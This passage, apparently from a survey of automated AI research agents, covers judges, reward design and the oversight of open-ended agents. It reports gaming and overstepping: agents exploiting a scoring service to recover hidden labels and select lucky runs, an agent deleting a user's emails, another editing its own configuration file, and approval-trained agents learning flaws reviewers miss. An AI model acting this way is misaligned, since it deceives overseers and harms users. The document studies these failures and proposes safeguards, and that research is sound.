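One version of the judge only reasons about the plans and code. The other first runs pilot experiments for about five minutes, such as training on part of the data. The same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes and judges the candidates, so any gain can't come from using a stronger model as the judge.

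The test was AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one processor and ten runs per task. A score of 0 is the worst result among the agents compared, and a score of 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent chooses among 15 candidates | Average score after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning alone | 0.711 |
| By reasoning after pilot experiments | 0.729 |
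| By running all 15 and taking the best validation score | 0.748 |
| By running all 15 and taking the best test score | 0.759 |

The last two rows are upper bounds because the time for the extra runs wasn't counted. Reasoning alone achieved about 42% of the gain from running everything and comparing validation scores, and pilot experiments achieved about 70%. Runs with either judge reached the random-choice score of 0.684 after roughly 15 hours. Their advantage was small. They beat runs without a judge about 59% of the time, and the 95% confidence intervals start barely above 50%.

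Foster and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs of candidates from older runs. Three leading models picked the better candidate 65–67% of the time by reasoning alone. Five minutes of pilot experiments raised GPT-5's accuracy from 65% to 78.5%, and four hours raised it to 84.0%. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports 63.6% accuracy, similar to the result from reasoning alone, for a system that predicts which of two research ideas will perform better.

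Even with 65% accuracy, a tournament finds the best candidate more often than a random pick does. Suppose 16 candidates play four knockout rounds and each verdict is right 65% of the time, independently. The best candidate then wins about 18% of tournaments, compared with 6% for a random pick. At 78.5% accuracy, it wins about 38%.

Even the judge that ran no experiments relied on earlier test results. It was right 65% of the time when its reasoning cited no scores from previous runs and 81% of the time when it cited five or more. Its accuracy was slightly lower when it made arguments about a network's architecture. Some pairs may have had more relevant history than others, but the pattern fits the gains from pilot experiments.

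These judges forecast a score, which is a narrower task than judging interest. In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) screen ideas before testing them, using something closer to a community's taste. They trained a small model on 24,445 ICLR submissions to predict the average review score from the abstract. Their agent proposes an idea for improving an algorithm, and the system drops it if the predicted score is 5.5 or lower. Otherwise the agent writes the program, and an automatic checker measures how well it works.

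The reward model correctly predicted whether the reviewers' average score was above 5.5 for 72% of 100 abstracts from a later year. Human annotators were correct for 65%, GPT-5 for 53%, and the reward model before training for 37%, while guessing would give 50%. With only 100 abstracts, the 72% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the lead over human annotators may be due to chance.

Predicting reviews was a doubtful way to save tests. Over 400 steps on a problem about packing circles into a square, the filter rejected 151 ideas. Yu and colleagues ran these anyway, and 108 failed to execute while 43 worked. They count this as 71.5% accuracy. However, they also report that only 28.9% of the ideas the agent went on to execute on this problem succeeded. The rejected ideas were about as likely to work (28.5%), so rejecting ideas at random would have looked equally accurate. The filter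 may still have kept better ideas among those that ran, but the count doesn't measure how good they were.

On the same problem, the complete system packed 26 circles with radii adding up to 2.636, against a human record of 2.634, and 32 circles with radii adding up to 2.939, against a record of 2.936. These were its only wins over human records on eight problems. It also overtook ShinkaEvolve, a rival system that filters out programs too similar to earlier ones, on three of four problems within 1,000 steps. The two systems differ in more than their filters, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the predicted reviews contributed. Yu and colleagues warn that a review score does not measure usefulness.

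### Training directly on test results

Removing the judge removes its biases. Si and colleagues did this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* with two tasks. The agent had to improve how GRPO trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do mathematics (the post-training task) and speed up the training of a small language model from scratch (the pre-training task). It proposed ideas in plain language. For each idea, a language model wrote ten versions of the code change and corrected those that didn't fit the existing program. A cluster then ran the first version that fit. In the evolutionary search, the same model proposed the ideas and wrote the code.

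The evolutionary search worked in rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. In early rounds, half the ideas combined earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and the other half had to differ from what the agent had already tried. In later rounds, a larger share of the ideas were combinations.

| | Baseline | Best from search | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
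| Pre-training: minutes to reach the target | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human standard was the best student in a Stanford course for post-training, and a public leaderboard where enthusiasts had competed for much longer for pre-training. The search fell far short of the pre-training standard. The winning post-training recipe was also less inventive than one might expect from its score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found early in the search that a simpler method without GRPO's clipping worked better in this setting, and it reached 69.4% by tuning that method's numerical settings.

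Reinforcement learning on the same rewards raised the average result but not the best one, and the size of the rewards helps explain why. In pre-training, the reward was 1 divided by the model's final loss (its prediction error), or 0 if the idea's code failed. The baseline's loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.307, and the best recipe from the whole search, with a loss of 3.141, gives 0.318. Code that ran and matched the baseline therefore got 0.307 more than code that failed, but matching the best recipe added only another 0.011.

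Over training, the average reward on the pre-training task rose from 0.194 to 0.246. A rise in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would produce the same increase even if every working idea only matched the baseline. The final average was still below what the unmodified baseline would have received. The policy also learned to produce shorter reasoning before answering, since ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run.

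Good and mediocre ideas differed more in post-training, but GRPO still favours safe ideas. Suppose a safe idea always runs and scores 0.48, while a bold one runs 40% of the time and scores 0.65 when it does. Counting failures as zero, the bold idea averages 0.26, so training makes it rarer, even though at least one of a few dozen bold ideas would almost certainly run and beat every safe one.

Si and colleagues tried two bonuses to prevent the collapse:

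- **A length bonus** paid for longer output, up to 0.3 points. The model stopped shortening its reasoning, but the total reward no longer rose.
- **A diversity bonus** subtracted points for sharing words with the previous round's ideas. The overlap stayed steady and the results improved over time, but not clearly faster than without the bonus.

Both experiments were stopped early, as was one that showed the model examples from the previous round, so none is a thorough test. But both bonuses reward features of the text, and an agent can describe the same method in many ways.

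In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose software improvements, using a judge that had learned from a code repository's history which past changes proved useful. During GRPO training, measures of variety in wording changed by 2–8%, while measures of variety in methods worsened by 18–29%. *REI* provides the before-and-after comparison missing from the studies of sameness discussed earlier, though its judge assessed usefulness instead of interest.

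More accurate judges narrowed the range of ideas further. Zou and colleagues compared three judges that ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. After training, the most common family of methods made up 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% of the ideas respectively. Some families do bring quicker gains, and the policy learns this more reliably from an accurate judge. Improving the judge therefore doesn't protect variety, even though it is the obvious remedy for overoptimization.

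Their remedy labels each idea with its family and adjusts the reward:

$$\tilde R_i=R_i-\beta\,s\,\varphi(c_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the judge's score, $s$ is the spread of scores in the group, $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\varphi(c_i)$ is how far the usual score of idea $i$'s family is above or below that of other families. The best idea from each family in the group keeps its original score.

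Suppose changes to the loss formula usually score one standard deviation above other families, with $s=0.2$ and $\beta=0.5$. The best loss idea keeps its full score, but the second-best drops from 0.70 to 0.60. It then ranks below a user-modelling idea with 0.65, if user modelling is an average family.

On a benchmark built from the pre-training leaderboard, the correction reduced the share of the most common family of methods from 62.1% under plain GRPO to 33.5%. The model's eight suggestions included the right family 91.3% of the time, up from 69.6%. In a commercial recommendation system, where engineers' tools built and trained every proposal, the model's first idea reduced the loss in 69% of cases, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. The model scored 68% without the correction, so nearly all of that lead came from learning the company's engineering history. With three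 tries, the correction helped more, raising the success rate from 79% to 83%.

Another remedy changes what training optimizes. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that a discovery needs one excellent solution and that the average attempt doesn't matter. They replace the average reward with

$$J_\beta=\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the highest rewards. In the example with the safe and bold ideas, $\beta=1$ still favours the safe one, because $e^{0.48}\approx1.62$ exceeds $0.4\,e^{0.65}+0.6\approx1.37$. With $\beta=10$, the safe idea is worth about 122 and the bold one about 267.

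They trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, separately on each problem, at a cost of about \$500. It found a program for a standard computation on graphics processors that took 1,161 microseconds, against 1,371 for the best human entry, and set new records in mathematics and single-cell data analysis. The method also starts many attempts from the best earlier solutions, so these results aren't due to the new objective alone. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a large $\beta$ can draw training away from promising directions that still score badly. It adds a prediction-error bonus, the same kind of curiosity reward that fails when an agent is shown a noisy television.

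### Learning what is interesting from what proved useful

Zou and colleagues' judge learned what helps one kind of software. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an agent that has no set problem and must decide which mathematical concepts to develop.

The FERMAT environment starts with a few definitions. The agent applies fixed rules to make new definitions and conjectures, and an automatic prover tries to settle the conjectures. For example, one rule turns "$x$ times $z$ equals $y$" into "there is some $z$ such that $x$ times $z$ equals $y$", which is the definition of divisibility. Most combinations of rules lead to nothing worthwhile, so the agent needs a way to choose promising ones.

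The guide is a short Python program. It takes a mathematical object and the theory built so far and returns a number, and the agent prefers to build on objects with high numbers. An outer search then improves the program:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes new programs based on the best existing ones.
2. The agent explores mathematics with each program for 60 seconds at a time.
3. Each program's score is the average number of objects the agent rediscovered from a hidden list. For number theory, the list has 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems that Tsoukalas and colleagues took from an introductory textbook.
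4. The best programs become the models for the next round. In one version, EvoAbstract, the language model also extracts useful pieces of code from them into a shared library.

The agent follows an inner measure of interest, and a separate outer reward measures whether following it was useful. The table shows the average number of rediscoveries.

| Measure of interest | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Starting from a finite field |
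|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Hand-written novelty measure | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Hand-written preference for simple constructions | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| Evolved program, no shared library | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| Evolved program with shared library (EvoAbstract) | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

GPT-4o, the larger model, wrote its programs without seeing any scores. Starting from basic arithmetic, even its best program did far worse than the programs GPT-4o-mini revised in response to results. GPT-4o's programs often gave high scores to heavily connected objects that proved unproductive, while GPT-4o-mini's revised programs rewarded features such as a good balance between examples and counterexamples. The shared library made no consistent difference. It sped up early progress from two of the starting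 points, but the language model then kept reusing the same pieces.

From basic arithmetic, the agent reached powers and prime numbers. It found few of the listed conjectures, and even the best programs gave too much weight to equality, which is essential at the start but later produced many empty statements. The outer reward is 1 for anything on the list and 0 otherwise, so an important concept that no textbook contains would score 0. The test therefore measures whether the agent recovered things that people already considered worth teaching. This is a sensible way to calibrate a sense of interest, but it still relies on human judgment, applied in making the list rather than to the agent's individual choices.

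### Optimizing the test

A test is also a reward, and agents can exploit it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety: training a strong model when only a weaker model can supply the labels. The score was the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

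so 0 means no improvement on the weak model and 1 means that the weak labels cost nothing. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using about 800 hours of agent time and \$18,000.

The researchers had balanced the data to remove shortcuts and kept the correct labels out of the agents' reach. The agents still found patterns that gave away answers without solving the problem, selected lucky runs and used the scoring service's feedback to recover some hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and blocking them led to new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten for the whole project.

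Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, the 0.97 is partly the best of many scored attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the discovered methods on new kinds of data, mathematics and code. The top method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. When they adapted one of the stronger methods to a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents improve several safety benchmarks at once while preserving general ability, which makes it harder to score well by exploiting a single benchmark. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for how a model behaves in the real world.

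Even when nobody cheats, a quick test can mislead by favouring ideas whose value shows up early. Zou and colleagues note that changing the loss formula improves a recommender's score immediately, while modelling a user's several interests may improve it only over many rounds. Si and colleagues tested pre-training ideas in 25-minute runs on a small model and didn't check whether the winning ideas also help large models. In Foster and colleagues' pilot experiments, leaving out the learning-rate schedule made the judge's choices much less accurate, because some candidates depended on it.

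### What judgment can add

A judge adds little when researchers have the resources to run a full test and the test measures the right thing. Foster and colleagues got better results by running all 15 candidates than by using any judge, so their judges are useful because they take fewer resources than running every candidate. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly argue that predicting results lets a researcher save computing time for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.

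After ideas are tested, judgment has a different role, which is to interpret the results. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave models the findings of Si and colleagues' study and asked what to do next. Because over 90% of the ideas ran, Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that running ideas was a solved problem and proposed changing the training objective. Si and colleagues chose to improve the system that runs the ideas, because complex ideas still failed and training had therefore abandoned them. The benchmark counts Opus's choice as wrong, yet Yuksekgonul and colleagues succeeded by changing the objective. The same measurements support both plans, and only further research could show which is better.

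Judgment also matters for keeping a search broad. Wen and colleagues' agents soon converged on a few approaches when left to themselves. When each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, they stayed varied, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Wen and colleagues conclude that if only results count, research may need diversity more than taste. This is plausible for a problem where nine agents can try nine directions and compare scores within days. It is much less plausible when one attempt takes years, because nobody has time to try every direction that is merely different.

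Finally, testing an idea does not determine which outcome should be measured. A hospital can run a trial to find out whether getting patients to walk on the day of a knee operation lets them go home sooner. It could instead measure their pain a year later, which takes longer and may favour a different treatment. An agent rewarded for shorter stays would get better at shortening stays, but none of its results would show that it should have studied pain.

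## Are research agents that choose their own questions harder to oversee?

A person who sets a research question usually has some idea of what a good answer would look like and what harm it could do. Anyone overseeing an open-ended agent has to judge both for questions that nobody has asked yet.

### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended search is harder to oversee because designers influence it so indirectly. Developers who want an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but those who want discoveries they can't describe in advance have to reward something they hope will lead to them, such as novelty or a judge's interest. Evolution, the extreme case, selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence and appetites that now make many people ill. An observer who knew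 only the selection rule could hardly have predicted either.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what each scientist works on and who may read the results, which probably prevents many discoveries. Experience with living things gives mixed evidence about how much control is possible. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production created "killer bees".

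The paper suggests several safeguards and is frank about their costs:

- People could choose which results the search builds on, as Picbreeder's visitors did, but this can be "intractably expensive". A model of human preferences would reduce the cost, but the search could then exploit the model's mistakes.
- The search could try to find good solutions without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. One proposed test uses MAP-Elites and asks a program to fill some cells of the grid while never finding a good solution for certain forbidden cells. Nobody knows how much this would slow a search.
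- Programs could explain automatically how a newly invented agent works. Existing methods often need manual analysis and suit particular kinds of neural network.
- Shared benchmarks would let researchers compare safety methods, though researchers tend to overfit to benchmarks.

Ecoffet and colleagues tested none of these and offer "few confident recommendations".

### Who can still follow the work?

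Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in a way that makes the overseer's problem precise. An observer sees a series of outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting output $T$ after seeing the first $t$ outputs. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later output $T'$ that is harder to predict:

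$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more outputs always helps, so that for all $t<t'<T$

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both.

Suppose a mathematician has read an agent's first 10 papers and would predict paper 20 with an error of 3 and paper 40 with an error of 5. The error is larger for the later paper, as novelty requires. After the mathematician has read 30 papers, the error for paper 40 falls to 2, as learnability requires. Television static fails the novelty requirement because, once the observer has learned that the pixels are random, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability requirement because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The definition has no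 separate term for interestingness, so the observer's choice of error measure determines which features count.

Suppose that from paper 60 onwards, the proofs are too long for the mathematician to follow. Reading more of them doesn't improve the mathematician's predictions, so the agent is no longer open-ended for this reader. It may still be open-ended for a model with a larger memory. If that model is also the judge, the agent can keep earning rewards for work that no person understands. Hughes and colleagues therefore give human observers priority on questions of safety, and they suggest building systems that explain their discoveries or even aim to teach people about them. An agent that has to wait for its readers to understand would presumably make discoveries more slowly.

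Unpredictable outputs aren't necessarily dangerous, though. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and could teach them something. Its overseers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it could only play Go. A research agent that can run code or order chemicals has no such limit unless somebody restricts what it can do.

### Why one safety check isn't enough

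Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add harm to this definition. If $h(A)$ is the harm from an output $A$ and $M_t$ is what the observer knows at time $t$, the estimated risk is

$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t]$$

and the output is acceptable if this is no more than a threshold $\epsilon$. A safety check fails over time if one output passes and a later one exceeds the threshold. For example, a reviewer might approve an agent after reading 100 ideas about hospital schedules, with an average risk of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.05. Idea 5,000 might be about a new toxin, with a risk of 0.2. Ideas can get stranger without getting more dangerous, so this failure isn't inevitable, but the first 100 ideas give the reviewer little evidence about idea 5,000.

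Sheth and colleagues cite early problems with agents built with OpenClaw, a popular agent program. One began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its memory and lost an instruction to ask first. Another reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Neither was an open-ended research agent, but both cases show that an agent's initial instructions may be lost or changed during a long run.

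They also argue that an open-ended system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, so developers should state which they are giving up. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with examples rather than measuring it. They don't want to restrict all open-ended AI, and they accept weaker guarantees for art or games than for drug discovery. Their safeguards include limits on how much each output may differ from the last, and overseers that evolve alongside the system. They present these as research directions rather than tested methods.

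### Harm is missing from the reward

A judge asked only whether an idea is interesting has no reason to mark it down for being dangerous. A way to make a pathogen more transmissible, for example, could be novel, surprising and important. Adding feasibility to the reward makes this worse, because a dangerous idea that would work then scores higher than one that wouldn't. *TIGER*'s quality judge gives each idea five scores, none of which measures harm. Kale and colleagues warn that their citation-based generator could produce ideas optimized for attention instead of long-term benefit to society.

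*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a case in which Urbina and colleagues inverted a drug-design model so that it generated lethal compounds. They changed the goal deliberately, whereas a reward for interestingness simply doesn't account for harm. But the case shows that a model that can find useful molecules can also find deadly ones, depending on the goal it is given.

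If harm is subtracted from the reward as a penalty, a sufficiently interesting idea can outweigh it. For example, an idea that scores 0.9 for interest and 0.2 for harm gets 0.7, which beats a harmless idea with 0.6 for interest. A fixed limit on harm, like the minimal criterion in novelty search, avoids this by rejecting any idea that exceeds the limit, however interesting it is. Even then, if rejected ideas earn zero reward, training will favour whatever wording gets past the harm reviewer. Developers would therefore need some reviewers whose verdicts never enter the reward.

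### When approval is the only test

An agent can also win approval through presentation. *HindSight* (2026) compared language models' scores for research ideas with papers published in the following 30 months. The models gave higher scores to ambitious, broadly stated ideas, and their novelty scores were negatively correlated with the ideas' later impact. *HindSight* can't credit a good idea that nobody pursued, but its result is another reason not to train on such scores alone.

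In many fields, experiments can expose a well-presented mistake. In safety research, Anthropic and others have benchmarks for common failures such as deception and sycophancy. Conceptual questions are harder to check, for example whether a result about today's models applies to much more capable ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such questions "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. The paper includes choosing research directions in this category.

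The UK AI Security Institute argues that training an agent on reviewers' approvals teaches it to write proposals whose flaws reviewers miss, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose 50 proposals have an obvious flaw, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 have a subtle one, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers would then approve five of the obviously flawed proposals and 45 of the subtly flawed ones, and the agent would learn from those approvals. Producing more research doesn't necessarily help, because ten papers that share one mistaken assumption can look like ten independent pieces of evidence.

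Science usually recovers from such mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and then relativity led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this process, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

There is still a case for judged rewards here. Baig and colleagues argue that human judgment has to serve as the standard for the tasks that are hardest to verify. Developers could train only on tasks with checkable answers and hope the skill transfers, but they would need human judgment to find out whether it had.

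People also agree more in some conceptual areas than the low agreement about research proposals suggests. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Experts rated the quality of each argument without having to settle who was right. From the raters' agreement, the researchers estimate that an ideal judge's ratings would correlate at about 0.85 with the experts' average, as Epoch AI explains.

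This supports rewarding good arguments more than it supports rewarding interesting questions, since an agent can argue well about something unimportant. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a reward model trained on the ratings would mostly learn one researcher's standards. Agreement also doesn't prove correctness, since physicists once agreed that the aether existed. But having people judge a proposal's arguments separately gives the agent fewer chances to win approval through its overall presentation.

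### What would safeguards cost?

| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate harm review | Extra model calls at each stage and before each use of a tool | Tested on high-risk tasks |
| Human approval before experiments | Delay and reviewers' time | Proposal only |
| Fresh human ratings during training | About one researcher-hour per usable comparison | Proposal only for interest rewards |
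| Blind audits of accepted and rejected ideas | Experts' time, plus any experiments | Proposal only, with some related results |

Harm review has the best evidence. *SafeScientist* (2025) introduced a research system with separate safety checks, along with a benchmark of 240 high-risk tasks. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) improved the checks by passing warnings from one stage of the research to the next. It also judges each tool use in light of earlier ones, because several harmless-looking steps can add up to a dangerous project. Five systems without a separate review, including versions of The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist, rejected 0–22% of the high-risk tasks. *SafeScientist* rejected 85–90% and *SciTrace* 92–95%, and the quality scores for *SciTrace*'s work were no lower.

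These rejection rates come only from dangerous tasks, so they don't show how often the review would block harmless research. The tasks also came from the benchmark, whereas an open-ended agent might reach a dangerous idea gradually through its own questions. The reviewer was the same language model as the agent, so it may share the agent's blind spots. Developers can't skip the review just because the underlying model passed safety tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that such tests aren't valid evidence about a system that can also browse the web and run code.

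*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) proposes that a person should have to authorize any physical experiment that an AI system initiates, and that the laboratory should log the decision. The deleted emails suggest that the laboratory's equipment should enforce this rule, since an agent can lose an instruction. The rule would restrict the agent's actions without restricting its ideas, but it comes too late if the written idea is itself hazardous. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also expects ethics boards to face many more proposals, which could leave them less time for each. People can set limits on publication too. Yamada and colleagues agreed in advance to withdraw all their AI-written papers after peer review, so they wouldn't be tempted to publish one that scored well.

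Fresh human ratings would help a judge keep up with ideas unlike those it learned from. Zhang and colleagues proposed updating OMNI's model of interestingness this way but didn't test it. Baig and colleagues scheduled 90 researcher-hours for their benchmark (four researchers for two and a half hours on each of nine groups of questions) and got 92 usable comparisons. Scientific Thinker's training used 28 comparisons for each group of eight ideas. At the benchmark's rate, researchers would need about 110,000 hours to make those comparisons for one group per paper across its 4,000 papers, so people could realistically check only a small sample.

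In a blind audit, experts would assess a mix of ideas that the judge had accepted or rejected, without knowing which were which. Reading the proposals would be relatively quick, but their presentation could mislead the experts as well as the judge. Carrying out the ideas would be a better test but take far longer. Si and colleagues reported 103 hours per project, so auditing 20 accepted and 20 rejected ideas this way would take over 4,000 hours.

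Audits are much easier when developers can run the ideas as code, as Yu and colleagues did with those that AlphaResearch's filter had rejected. For conceptual research, developers could compare accepted and rejected ideas with later publications, as *HindSight* does. But they would have to wait years, and they would still undervalue questions that only the agent thought to ask.
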